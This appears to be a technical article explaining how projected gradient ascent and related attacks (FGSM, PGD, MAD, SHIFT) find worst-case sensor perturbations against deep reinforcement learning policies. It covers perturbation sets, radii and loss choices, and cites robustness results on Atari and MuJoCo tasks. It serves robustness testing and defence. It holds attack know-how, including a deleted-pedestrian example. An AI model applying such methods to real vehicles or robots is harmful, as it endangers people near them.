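# Finding worst-case observations for deep reinforcement learning policies by projected gradient ascent

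## What the search looks for and who runs it

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to make a series of decisions, such as the moves of a video game or the motor commands of a walking robot. The network bases its decisions on observations, such as screen pixels, joint angles or a position reading. A small error in an observation can change the decision, and some errors do far more harm than others of the same size. The worst-case observation is the input, among all those within a stated distance of the correct one, that most changes or most damages what the network does. The usual method for finding it is projected gradient ascent, which computes how a measure of harm changes with each number in the input, shifts the input slightly in the harmful direction, moves it back within the stated distance if it has gone too far, and repeats.

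### The agent and its observations

Suppose the agent is a small delivery robot in a corridor. The state is the robot's true position and speed, and where the walls are. The observation is the robot's sensor readings, which may differ from the true state. An action is a steering command. After each action, the environment moves to a new state and returns a reward, a number that is high for progress towards the goal and very low for hitting a wall.

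A policy $\pi$ maps an observation to an action, or to a probability distribution over actions. Here it is a neural network. Training adjusts the network's weights to raise the expected sum of rewards $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, gives the standard definitions of two quantities that come up constantly. The state value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected sum of discounted rewards from state $s$ onwards when the agent follows $\pi$. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same sum when the agent first takes action $a$ and then follows $\pi$. If the robot is close to a wall, $Q$ is much lower for steering into the wall than for going straight, and the difference is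 the expected reward lost through that one mistake. A critic is a network trained to estimate $V$ or $Q$.

### An adversary between the sensor and the policy

The textbook model of all this is the Markov decision process (MDP), in which the next state depends only on the current state and the action. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, added one ingredient and called the result a state-adversarial MDP, or SA-MDP. The ingredient is an adversary $\nu$, a function that replaces the true state $s$ with another state $\nu(s)$ before the policy receives it. The replacement must come from a perturbation set $B(s)$, which lists everything the adversary may show in place of $s$. One time step then runs as follows:

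1. The environment is in the true state $s$.
2. The adversary picks $\nu(s)$ from $B(s)$.
3. The agent draws its action from $\pi(\cdot \mid \nu(s))$.
4. The environment moves on from $s$, not from $\nu(s)$, and pays the reward that the action earns in $s$.

If the robot is 1.00 m from the wall and its range sensor is accurate to 5 cm, $B(s)$ holds every reading from 0.95 m to 1.05 m. If the adversary shows 1.05 m, the robot steers as if the wall were 1.05 m away, though it is still at 1.00 m. The adversary can also represent the worst measurement error, with no attacker involved, as in Zhang and colleagues' example of a car that plans its route from a faulty GPS position. They assume that the adversary $\nu$ is deterministic, depends only on the current state and does not change over time. This fits an attack on a network with frozen weights, where the same state always yields the same perturbation.

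False observations alone can reduce a policy's value from the maximum to zero, as Zhang and colleagues show in an example with three states and two actions. The second action gives a reward of 1 in state 1, the first action gives a reward of 1 in states 2 and 3, and every other choice gives 0. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a policy that always picks the rewarded action has a value of $1/(1-0.99) = 100$ from any state. The adversary may show any state in place of any other. If it shows state 2 when the true state is 1, and state 1 when the true state is 2 or 3, the same policy picks the wrong action every time and its value falls to 0. A policy that picks between the two actions at random with equal probability ignores its observations, so its value is 50 with or without the adversary. A realistic perturbation set is much smaller, but the example shows that the best policy for clean observations need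 not be the best for corrupted ones.

Schott and colleagues classify perturbations by what the adversary changes, using a self-driving car as an example. An adversary that perturbs actions lets the car choose a steering angle $\alpha$ but makes it execute $\alpha + \epsilon$. One that perturbs the dynamics makes the surrounding vehicles speed up or slow down, so that a lane change leads to a different traffic situation than usual. One that perturbs the state physically moves the other vehicles. In the SA-MDP, the adversary changes only the observation and leaves the road, the traffic and the steering as they are. A false observation therefore affects the future only if it changes the policy's decision, so the search focuses on the action the network outputs.

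Zhang and colleagues point out that the older formal models do not cover this case either. In a partially observable MDP, the observations are noisy, but they follow fixed probabilities instead of being chosen to harm the agent. In a robust MDP, the agent observes the true state, but the transition probabilities are adversarial. In a two-player Markov game, both players observe the true state, and the opponent's moves change it.

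Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, question the realism of observation attacks because most require real-time access to the agent to rewrite its input while it runs. They studied an adversary that instead changes the environment itself once, before the episode starts, by placing onions and dishes on counters in the cooking game Overcooked. Their objection is strong when the perturbation represents an attacker tampering with the sensor feed, but much weaker when it represents sensor error, which naturally alters the input while the agent runs.

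### The inner maximisation and its two users

For a single time step, the whole task fits in one line:

$$\max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} L(\hat{s};\, s, \pi)$$

Here $s$ is the true state, $\hat{s}$ is a candidate observation, and $L$ is a measure of harm, such as the distance between the action distributions at $\hat{s}$ and $s$. The search adjusts only $\hat{s}$ and keeps the policy's weights fixed, the reverse of ordinary training. Schott and colleagues also give the converse problem of finding the smallest perturbation that changes the output at all. That problem yields a distance, whereas the expression above yields the amount of damage for a fixed perturbation budget.

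The name "inner maximisation" comes from work on image classifiers. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote robust training as a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \right]$$

In this formula, $\theta$ denotes the network's weights, $x$ an image, $y$ its correct label and $\mathcal{S}$ the allowed perturbations. The inner part is the problem of attacking a given network, and the outer part is the problem of training a network so that this attack has little effect.

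Attackers and testers run the same search as trainers, but on a frozen policy. They solve only the inner problem, once for each time step under attack. A trainer solves it for the states in every batch, updates the weights, and then has to search again, because the worst observation for the old weights may not be the worst for the new ones. If a search takes ten gradient steps, each batch needs roughly ten extra forward and backward passes through the network. A tester can usually run a much longer search than a trainer can.

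Neither the tester nor the trainer gets an exact answer. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), also on image classifiers, describes finding the true optimum as NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time. Attacks therefore approximate it. If an attack misses the worst observation, a tester overstates the policy's robustness, and a trainer trains the policy on examples that are too easy.

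### Projected gradient ascent, line by line

The standard approximation, with step size $\alpha$ and $K$ steps, takes five lines:

```
1  start:     x ← a point in B(s)
2  gradient:  g ← gradient of L at x, with respect to x
3  step:      x ← x + α · sign(g)
4  project:   x ← the point of B(s) nearest to x
5  repeat lines 2 to 4 until K steps are done, then return x
```

Line 3 keeps only the sign of each gradient component, so every number in the observation moves up or down by the same amount. This form is used for perturbation sets that limit each number separately. In the corridor example, if the harm grows with the reported distance and $\alpha$ is 0.02 m, the search moves from 1.00 to 1.02 to 1.04 m. The next step reaches 1.06 m, which is outside the sensor's error range, so line 4 brings it back to 1.05 m. The answer is obvious when the observation is a single number, but not when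 it has thousands of pixels, and the gradient gives the direction for every pixel at once.

The usual abbreviation is PGD, for projected gradient *descent*, although the search ascends the loss $L$. Optimisation software conventionally minimises, and descending on $-L$ is the same as ascending on $L$, so Mądry and colleagues describe their attack as projected gradient descent on the negative loss.

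The main assumption about the attacker is in line 2, which requires access to the network's architecture and weights. With that access, known as the white-box setting, backpropagation can compute the gradient with little computation. Testers and trainers already have this access because the network is theirs.

Keeping a policy's weights secret is a weak defence, at least when the attacker can train on the same task. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) trained a second policy on the same game, computed perturbations against it, and fed them to the target. In one version the attacker knew the target's training algorithm and architecture but not its random initialisation; in a harder version the attacker did not know the algorithm either. The perturbations did less damage when the attacker knew less, but for most games those transferred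 between training algorithms still lowered the score significantly, especially at larger sizes.

### From image classifiers to policies

The one-step ancestor of PGD is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced for image classifiers. It takes the gradient once and moves every pixel by the full budget $\epsilon$:

$$\hat{x} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$$

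In one test, a network misclassified 89.4% of the images made this way, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

The reason such a crude step works is easiest to see for a linear function $w^\top x$. Adding $\epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(w)$ changes the output by $\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$, the largest change possible for a perturbation of that size, and the sum grows with the number of inputs. An Atari policy of the kind Huang and colleagues attacked receives four frames of 84 × 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. If all the weights had the same magnitude $|w|$, changing each pixel by 0.001 in the direction of its weight's sign would move the output by about 28 $|w|$. Changes of the same size in random directions would mostly cancel, typically moving the output by about 0.17 $|w|$. Deep networks are not linear, but Huang and colleagues note that they often behave linearly over surprisingly large regions.

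One large step can overshoot where the network curves. Kurakin and colleagues instead took several smaller steps and clipped the result to the same budget. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) reports that this produced better results than the single step. *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (Korkmaz, 2021) treats this iterated version and PGD as the same method.

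Researchers began applying FGSM to reinforcement learning in 2017, and more than one group has a claim to being first. Huang and colleagues call their study the first to show adversarial examples to a policy at test time, but Schott and colleagues credit Behzadan and Munir with an earlier demonstration. Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, describe their work as concurrent and independent.

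Huang and colleagues ran the broader experiment, using four Atari games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders) and three training algorithms. DQN learns $Q$ for each action and takes the action with the highest value, while TRPO and A3C learn a distribution over actions directly. For each combination of game and algorithm, they trained five policies from different random initialisations, kept up to three of the best, and averaged the score over ten episodes. Because observations have no correct action label, they treated the policy's preferred action as correct and changed the observation to steer the policy away from it. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a change of at most 0.001 per pixel cut the score by 50% or more in many cases. All three algorithms produced vulnerable policies, and DQN's were the most vulnerable. For the same $\epsilon$, an attack that concentrated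 the allowed change on a few pixels lowered the score even more, in one case by adding a fake ball to Pong.

The changes of 0.001 behind the 50% figure vanish when the image is converted to ordinary 8-bit pixels, so an attacker who could write only 8-bit images could not deliver them. But Huang and colleagues chose FGSM because it took little compute, and accepted a lower success rate, so their numbers probably understate how far the scores could fall.

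Kos and Song tested only A3C on Pong, but they studied questions that do not arise with image classifiers. They first compared the attack with random noise. Noise of up to 0.02 per pixel barely affected the agent, and noise of at least 0.05 severely degraded its play, while FGSM succeeded at far lower levels, in line with the linear calculation above. They then varied the timing of the attack. Perturbing every tenth frame and leaving the rest clean (about 125 perturbations an episode) was not very effective. Perturbing only the frames in which the critic's value estimate exceeded a threshold, when the agent was close to scoring, took about 120 perturbations and was much more effective. Computing a new perturbation every tenth frame and reusing it in between worked as well as computing one for every frame. They also found that retraining the agent on perturbed frames made it resistant to FGSM,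 including at perturbation sizes not used in retraining, though they warned that slower, optimisation-based attacks might still succeed.

Stronger searches followed within the year. Mądry and colleagues made multi-step PGD the reference attack for image classifiers. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017) applied repeated search to policies, using a loss that steers them toward the worst available action. They also degraded policies for control tasks such as Cart-pole, whose observations are a short list of physical quantities. Earlier attacks on policies had all used images, so their success might have been due to the large number of pixels.

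When Zhang and colleagues defined the SA-MDP in 2020, they noted that its assumptions fitted the earlier attacks, which depend only on the current state and a frozen network. They also tested ten-step PGD on a DQN with no defence, allowing each pixel to change by at most 1/255, a single level of an 8-bit image. The average score over 50 episodes of Pong fell from 21, the maximum, to −21, the minimum. In Freeway it fell from 34 to 0.

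## Setting the perturbation set: norm, radius and projection

Line 4 of the search moves a candidate observation back to the nearest point of $B(s)$, so we must define $B(s)$ before the search starts. Zhang and colleagues point out that the problem can become trivial if the adversary can show the agent anything. They suggest limiting $B(s)$ to neighbouring states that suit the task, such as all readings within a sensor's error, so that the observation stays meaningful even when it is inaccurate. Research on images based the limit on human eyesight instead. Huang and colleagues cite the finding that a classifier can fail on an altered image that people can barely distinguish from the original.

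Both motives usually lead to an epsilon-ball, the set of all points within a distance $\epsilon$ of the true observation. $\epsilon$ is called the radius, or budget. A norm measures distance by assigning a size to any change in a list of numbers.

### Two balls and their projections

The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single number, and the $\ell_2$ norm is ordinary straight-line length. For an observation with $n$ numbers, the two balls are:

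$$B_\infty(s) = \{x : \max_i |x_i - s_i| \le \epsilon\} \qquad B_2(s) = \Big\{x : \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (x_i - s_i)^2} \le \epsilon\Big\}$$

With two inputs, the $\ell_\infty$ ball is a square of side $2\epsilon$ and the $\ell_2$ ball is a disc. The $\ell_\infty$ ball limits the change to each input separately, so a full change to one pixel leaves just as much room to change the next. It therefore suits sensors that each have their own tolerance. In the $\ell_2$ ball, all the inputs share one limit, which suits cases where the total size of the disturbance is limited. Zhang and colleagues used $\ell_\infty$ in their experiments.

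To project onto the $\ell_\infty$ ball, the search clips each input separately:

$$x_i \leftarrow \min(\max(x_i,\; s_i - \epsilon),\; s_i + \epsilon)$$

Pixels also have a valid range, here 0 to 1. If a pixel's true value is 0.97, the radius is 0.05, and a gradient step pushes the pixel to 1.04, clipping to the ball gives 1.02, and then clipping to the valid range gives 1.0. Together, the two limits restrict the pixel to the interval from 0.92 to 1.0, so clipping in either order gives the same result.

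To project onto the $\ell_2$ ball, the search shrinks the whole offset from $s$ if it is too long:

$$x \leftarrow s + (x - s)\cdot \min\!\left(1,\; \frac{\epsilon}{\lVert x - s\rVert_2}\right)$$

If the search has moved two inputs by $(0.3, 0.4)$, the offset has length 0.5. With a radius of 0.1, the projection multiplies the offset by 0.2 and returns $(0.06, 0.08)$, which points in the same direction and has length 0.1.

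The valid range is harder to handle here. If the true inputs are 0.97 and 0.5, the projected point is $(1.03, 0.58)$, and clipping it to the valid range gives $(1.0, 0.58)$. That point is allowed, but it is only 0.085 from the true observation. The allowed point nearest to the one before projection would have been about $(1.0, 0.595)$. Clipping therefore leaves a little of the perturbation budget unused, though later steps can recover part of it.

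The gradient step should also match the norm. For $\ell_\infty$, the search uses the sign of the gradient. For $\ell_2$, it divides the gradient by its $\ell_2$ norm, so the observation components with the largest gradients move most. Korkmaz writes FGSM with this normalization for a general norm, as $x + \epsilon \, \nabla_x J / \lVert \nabla_x J \rVert_p$, where $J$ is the loss and $p$ is the order of the norm.

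In Zhang and colleagues' attack on DQN, the operation they call a projection acts on the gradient instead of the observation. It takes the gradient's sign, and each of the $K$ steps typically has size $\epsilon/K$, so the total change to any input coordinate cannot exceed $\epsilon$. The search therefore stays in the ball, but a coordinate that moves the wrong way in one of ten steps ends at $0.8\epsilon$, short of the edge.

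### The radius and the scale of the observation

The choice of radius depends on the scale of the observation. The same set of range readings for the corridor robot has $\epsilon = 0.05$ in metres and $\epsilon = 50$ in millimetres. When an observation mixes metres, radians and metres per second, a single $\epsilon$ may allow a huge error in one input and a negligible one in another.

For simulated robots, Zhang and colleagues divide each input by its standard deviation. For DDPG, an algorithm that trains a deterministic policy, they compute the standard deviations from the states an ordinary DDPG policy visits without an adversary. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, each input may be wrong by up to 5% of its standard deviation. For a joint angle with a standard deviation of 0.4 radians, that is 0.02 radians, or about 1.1 degrees.

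This makes the inputs comparable, but it bases each input's allowance on how much the input varies rather than on how inaccurate its sensor is. A joint that hardly moves gets a tiny allowance even if its sensor is poor. If we know the sensors' tolerances, we can give each input its own radius $\epsilon_i$ instead. The ball becomes a box with unequal sides, and the projection still clips each input to its own interval.

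The table lists the $\ell_\infty$ radii that Zhang and colleagues used in 2020. All the tasks except Atari run in the MuJoCo physics engine. The last column gives the straight-line distance from the centre of the ball to a corner, where every input has changed by the full $\epsilon$.

| Task | Inputs $n$ | Radius $\epsilon$ | Scale | Corner distance $\epsilon\sqrt{n}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 17 | 0.05 | standard deviations | 0.21 |
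| Hopper | 11 | 0.075 | standard deviations | 0.25 |
| Humanoid | 376 | 0.075 | standard deviations | 1.45 |
| Ant | 111 | 0.2 | standard deviations | 2.11 |
| InvertedPendulum | 4 | 0.3 | standard deviations | 0.60 |
| Reacher | 11 | 1.5 | standard deviations | 4.97 |
| Atari, one 84 × 84 frame | 7,056 | 1/255 | pixel values from 0 to 1 | 0.33 |

For Hopper, one comparison in the paper's appendix lists a radius of 0.05, but this is probably a misprint because the attack scores match those reported elsewhere for 0.075.

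Even with inputs on a common scale, the radii for the robot tasks differ by a factor of 30. In Reacher, where a policy steers a jointed arm to a target, every input can be off by up to 1.5 standard deviations, which could easily describe a different arm position. Random perturbations give a quick check on whether a radius is too large. They barely changed the ordinary DDPG policy's average score in Ant, from 1487 to 1473, but lowered it in Reacher from −4.37 to −8.71. A low score under attack is weaker evidence of a flaw in the policy when random perturbations within the same radius already lower the score that much.

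Other researchers have chosen different radii for the same tasks. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2021) used $\epsilon = 0.02$ for Walker2d and Humanoid, and found that attacks based on the state value $V$ needed at least 0.2 to fool the policy effectively. This tenfold difference shows that a radius can be large enough for one measure of harm but too small for another. The radii from the two papers are comparable only if both groups scaled the observations the same way.

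Humanoid and Hopper have the same radius, but a corner of Humanoid's ball is almost six times as far from the centre because Humanoid has more inputs. An $\ell_2$ ball of radius 0.075 around a Humanoid observation would be far smaller, because a change spread evenly over all 376 inputs could move each by only about 0.004. Values of $\epsilon$ in different norms are therefore not comparable, even on the same task.

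### Pixels and rounding

An 8-bit pixel can only take whole values from 0 to 255. At $\epsilon = 1/255$, it can stay unchanged or move one level up or down within the ball, although a fully black or white pixel can move in only one direction. The search works with fractions of a level, so its result must be rounded to give an 8-bit image. Rounding removes an increase of 0.3 of a level and turns an increase of 0.7 into a full level. Because rounding can weaken one part of a perturbation and strengthen another, a tester who needs an 8-bit attack has to run the policy again on the rounded image.

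A single FGSM step of exactly 1/255 avoids the problem because it leaves every pixel at a displayable value. Ten steps of a tenth of that size do the same only for pixels whose gradient keeps its sign. A pixel that goes up six times and down four times ends 0.2 of a level above its starting point, and rounding erases the change.

Whether rounding matters depends on where the adversary gains access. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, follow Zhang and colleagues in converting the 210 × 160 colour screen to grey and shrinking it to 84 × 84 before the policy receives it. An adversary who changes the numbers just before they enter the network can use fractions if the software stores them, but one who changes the screen itself has to use 8-bit colours. The search must then also compute gradients through the grey conversion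 and the shrinking, and the shrinking can blend a changed pixel with its unchanged neighbours.

### Frames the policy has already received

Many Atari policies, including those that Huang and colleagues attacked, receive the last four frames together, because a single frame does not show which way a ball is moving. Each frame therefore appears in four consecutive observations, and the definition of $B(s)$ must specify whether the adversary may change the frame each time it appears.

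If $B(s)$ is a ball around the whole stack of frames, the adversary can give the same frame one perturbation when it is new and a different one a step later. In practice, this requires access to the agent's frame memory, or to the link between that memory and the network. An attacker who tampers with the camera can alter each frame only once, so the three older frames stay as the agent received them. The search then has 7,056 free variables instead of 28,224, and the projection has to reset the older frames to the values already shown.

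The camera attacker does not fit neatly into the SA-MDP, because the allowed observations depend on what the adversary showed earlier as well as on the true state. $B(s)$ is therefore not a function of $s$ unless the state includes the earlier perturbed frames. Each perturbation also remains in the next three observations.

With an $\ell_\infty$ ball, every stack that the camera attacker can produce also lies in the ball around the true stack, so the best adversary with access to the memory does at least as much damage as the best adversary at the camera. The full ball is the cautious choice for claiming that a policy is robust, but the older frames should stay fixed when claiming that an attack is feasible through the camera. Zhang and colleagues trained their Atari policies on single frames, and Sun and colleagues do not stack frames either, so their results do not depend on this choice.

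### A fixed radius or the smallest perturbation

Instead of fixing the radius, a tester can look for the smallest perturbation that changes the action, the converse problem that Schott and colleagues describe. Korkmaz applied it to Atari policies, using a method that Carlini and Wagner had developed for image classifiers:

$$\min_{\hat{s}} \lVert \hat{s} - s \rVert_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad \arg\max_a Q(\hat{s}, a) \ne \arg\max_a Q(s, a)$$

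The solution gives a distance $d(s)$ for each state. A fixed-radius attack in the same norm can change the action in $s$ only if $\epsilon$ is at least $d(s)$. Computing $d(s)$ for many states gives the share that is vulnerable at each radius, so the tester doesn't need to choose $\epsilon$ in advance.

The drawback is that any switch of action counts, whether fatal or harmless. The method also assumes a short list of actions. A robot's motor command changes slightly under almost any perturbation, so the tester would first have to decide how large a change matters. Because the search is approximate, the true distance may be smaller than the one it finds. A cruder alternative is to repeat an ordinary fixed-radius attack at several radii. Zhang and colleagues did this for policies trained with PPO, an algorithm that learns a probability distribution over actions. Under the strongest attack,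 their robustly trained policies scored higher than the ordinary ones at every radius.

Korkmaz used minimal perturbations to compare ordinary policies with policies trained by SA-DQN, Zhang and colleagues' robust version of DQN. Each perturbation had to change the preferred action while altering every pixel by less than 1/255. For the robust policies, the perturbations were concentrated at lower spatial frequencies, so they varied gradually across the image rather than from pixel to pixel. A fixed-radius attack with sign steps is poorly suited to revealing this pattern because it tends to push every pixel to the limit, whether or not that pixel matters.

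Korkmaz also states that this attack overcomes the certified defence within its certified bound. This cannot happen in a state that has a certificate, which proves that no perturbation in the ball changes the action there. But Zhang and colleagues certify individual states, not the whole policy. In their test runs of SA-DQN policies trained for certification, the certificates covered all actions in Freeway, 98.4% in BankHeist and 47.5% in RoadRunner. For SA-DQN policies trained with PGD, they covered none. Korkmaz's attack may well have succeeded in states without a certificate. That would expose gaps in the training method's coverage without refuting the proofs.

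### Perturbations outside the ball

A more basic objection is that a small ball leaves out the errors that matter most. Knocking a camera slightly askew shifts the whole image and can change pixels along the edges of objects by the full contrast between light and dark. That change may be more than a hundred times 1/255, although a person would hardly notice the shift.

Korkmaz pursued this objection in a 2023 paper, *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*. Its attacks change the image's brightness and contrast, or blur, rotate or shift it, and they need no knowledge of the policy. Zhang and colleagues' SA-DQN policies had kept a perfect 21 on Pong under ten-step PGD at 1/255, but this robustness inside the ball evidently did not carry over to these simple changes. When Sun and colleagues retested the attacks on Pong, an SA-DQN policy scored 11 after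 a change of brightness and contrast, −18 after a one-degree rotation, −20 after blurring and −21 after a small shift.

A different defence, DMBP, worked much better, with Pong scores between 14.6 and 20 under the same four attacks. It reconstructs the true frame from recent history using a diffusion model, a network that builds an image out of noise in several steps. Sun and colleagues add that people can easily see the larger versions of Korkmaz's changes, such as a rotation by three degrees. They were testing a competitor to their own attack, so an independent replication would be useful.

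Their own attack, SHIFT, changes what the image depicts. In one example, a car approaches a crosswalk and the attack deletes the pedestrian from the camera image. It works as follows:

1. Before the attack, a diffusion model learns from clean episodes to generate the next frame, given the last four frames and actions.
2. During the attack, the model generates a false frame $\hat{s}$ from noise. At each step, a gradient nudges the frame towards a lower $Q(s, \pi(\hat{s}))$, which is the value, in the true state, of the action that the false frame provokes.
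3. A second network, an autoencoder, has learned to compress and rebuild clean frames, and it rebuilds unfamiliar images badly. A further gradient step reduces this rebuilding error, which keeps the false frame plausible.

SHIFT therefore still uses gradients, but replaces the projection with learned models of plausible frames. One version, SHIFT-O, generates each frame from the true history. The other, SHIFT-I, generates it from the false frames the agent has already received, so the agent observes a continuous imaginary episode.

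The next table gives results on Freeway for DP-DQN, a defence that combines a policy trained to be pessimistic with a diffusion model that cleans the observation. An undefended DQN scores 34.1 on Freeway without an attack. The scores are averages over ten runs.

| Attack | Score | Actions changed | Rebuilding error |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, radius 1/255 | 30.0 | 3.5% | 3.45 |
| PGD, radius 15/255 | 29.0 | 3.2% | 4.36 |
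| Rotation by one degree | 27.2 | 26.9% | 6.41 |
| SHIFT-O | 21.8 | 22.8% | 1.02 |
| SHIFT-I | 10.6 | 51.4% | 1.05 |

SHIFT did more damage than the norm-bounded attacks, and its frames had lower autoencoder reconstruction error. The error comparison favours SHIFT because the attack explicitly reduces this error. But SHIFT also passed two separate tests for unusual jumps between consecutive frames, which detected PGD at 15/255 but not at 1/255. The rotation changed more actions than SHIFT-O but lowered the policy's score less, so the number of changed actions is a poor measure of damage.

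Sun and colleagues conclude that current defences look strong because norm-bounded attacks can barely alter the meaning of an image. Another possible explanation, given the PGD results, is that the search fails to find harmful observations inside the ball. The ball of radius 15/255 contains the ball of radius 1/255, so its worst observation must be at least as harmful. Yet the larger radius lowered the score by only one point, which is within the variation between runs, and did not increase the share of changed actions. The defence may neutralise everything in the larger ball, or the search may have missed observations that would have defeated it.

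The small ball is large enough to do damage when the policy has no defence. In Pong, PGD at 1/255 reduced a PPO policy to the minimum score, as it had the DQN. With the DMBP defence, the score was 20.8 under the same attack but only −20.0 under SHIFT-I. SHIFT reaches further than PGD, but it needs a separate diffusion model for every environment and takes about 0.2 seconds per frame, compared with 0.02 seconds for ten steps of PGD.

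The best argument for keeping the ball is that, if it is suitably small, the right action is normally the same as for the true observation, so a harmful change of action points to a fault in the policy. Without the ball, a perturbation could remove the pedestrian from the image, and a policy that drives on would have responded correctly to the image it received. Retraining on such images cannot teach the policy to brake for the missing pedestrian. It would need another source of information, such as a second sensor or a memory of earlier frames. A radius as large as Reacher's weakens this argument, because the perturbed observation may call for a different action.

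The ball is also easy to project onto, different groups can test exactly the same set, and a proof can cover every point in it. Comparison and proof are much harder with SHIFT, because its plausible images depend on what its networks have learned. Small rotations and shifts are still worth testing, since a loose camera mounting can produce them without an attacker. They involve only an angle and two distances, so a tester can try a fine grid of them.

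## Choosing the quantity to maximise

Once we have fixed $B(s)$, the search needs a measure of harm $L$ to climb. If the adversary alters only the current observation, the exact harm is the expected reward that the agent loses:

$$L^*(\hat{s}) = V^\pi(s) - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \hat{s})}\left[Q^\pi(s,a)\right]$$

The agent chooses its action based on $\hat{s}$, but the action takes effect in $s$. Nobody knows $Q^\pi$ exactly except in small tasks, so practical attacks maximise a substitute. Some substitutes measure how much the action changes, which requires only the policy network. Others use a critic to estimate the lost reward, so they are only as accurate as the critic.

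### Losses for a short list of actions

For a DQN policy, the usual substitute is cross-entropy, the loss that trains image classifiers. Let $a^*$ be the action that the policy prefers in the true state. The attack converts the network's outputs to probabilities and lowers the probability of $a^*$:

$$L_{\mathrm{CE}}(\hat{s}) = -\log p(a^* \mid \hat{s}), \qquad p(a \mid \hat{s}) = \frac{e^{Q(\hat{s},a)}}{\sum_b e^{Q(\hat{s},b)}}$$

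Zhang and colleagues used this loss in their ten-step PGD attack on Atari policies. But a DQN agent always takes the action with the highest $Q$, so a lower probability for $a^*$ has no effect until another action overtakes it. The Q-value margin measures this directly:

$$L_{\mathrm{margin}}(\hat{s}) = \max_{a \neq a^*} Q(\hat{s},a) - Q(\hat{s},a^*)$$

The agent changes its action exactly when the margin is positive. With two actions, cross-entropy equals $\log(1 + e^{L_{\mathrm{margin}}})$, so both losses rank all observations the same way. With more actions, the rankings can differ. For example, suppose one candidate observation gives four actions the values $(1.0, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9)$, with $a^*$ first, and another gives $(1.0, 1.1, -1, -1)$. The first has the higher cross-entropy, 1.31 against 0.87, but only the second changes the action, with a margin of $+0.1$.

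Neither loss depends on how bad the new action is. Suppose that in the corridor robot's true state, $Q$ is 10 for going straight, 9.9 for a slight turn away from the wall and −50 for a turn into it. Switching to the slight turn lowers $Q$ by 0.1 and switching to the turn into the wall lowers it by 60, but both count as successes. The switch to the slight turn is probably also easier to cause, because that action's value is so close to the best action's.

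Pattanaik and colleagues therefore aimed at the worst action, $a_w = \arg\min_a Q(s,a)$, and maximised its probability:

$$L_{\mathrm{target}}(\hat{s}) = \log p(a_w \mid \hat{s})$$

One objection to the loss used by Huang and colleagues is that lowering the probability of the best action need not raise that of the worst. This is correct, but a search that targets the worst action will fail if no reading in the ball produces that action. For example, the search may raise the probability that a robot turns into a wall from 0.1% to 5% without changing the robot's action, even though another reading would have caused a different serious mistake. If there are few actions, a tester can run a targeted search for each one and keep the successful search whose action has the lowest $Q(s,a)$.

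The target doesn't have to be the worst action. Korkmaz gives a version that looks for the smallest perturbation leading to any chosen action other than the best. Schott and colleagues describe the "enchanting attack", which chooses its target using a model that predicts where the agent will end up.

Pattanaik and colleagues tested their loss on Cart-pole and Mountain Car, with policies trained by a variant of DQN. Their attack computed one gradient, tried several distances along it, and kept the observation whose action had the lowest value in the true state. This did more damage than Huang and colleagues' FGSM attack, but so did random sampling with the same value check and no gradient. Following the targeted gradient for the same number of steps and keeping the last point did less damage than random sampling. Cart-pole has four inputs and Mountain Car has two, so random samples cover the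 ball fairly well. In these tests, checking each candidate against $Q(s,\cdot)$ seems to have mattered at least as much as the choice of loss.

### The divergence between clean and perturbed policies

A robot's motor command is a list of real numbers, so there is no second-best action to switch to. For these tasks, Zhang and colleagues proposed the maximal action difference (MAD) attack, which searches for the observation that moves the whole action distribution furthest. It measures the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid \hat{s})}$ over actions drawn from the clean policy:

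$$L_{\mathrm{MAD}}(\hat{s}) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid \hat{s})\big)$$

PPO policies for robots usually draw the action from a Gaussian distribution. The network outputs the mean $\mu(s)$, and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes the random variation around it, is the same in every state. The divergence then simplifies to:

$$L_{\mathrm{MAD}}(\hat{s}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(\mu(s)-\mu(\hat{s})\big)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} \big(\mu(s)-\mu(\hat{s})\big)$$

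With one motor and a standard deviation of 0.2, moving the mean by 0.1 gives a divergence of $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.1/0.2)^2 = 0.125$, and moving it by 0.2 gives 0.5. A DDPG policy has no random variation, so Zhang and colleagues set $\Sigma$ to the identity matrix, which turns the objective into the squared distance between the two actions.

MAD requires only the policy, not a critic, rewards or training records. Its main difficulty is that the gradient is zero at $\hat{s} = s$, so the search has to start from another point. With discrete actions, the KL divergence is close to the cross-entropy above when the clean policy gives nearly all its probability to $a^*$.

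### What the divergence implies about lost reward

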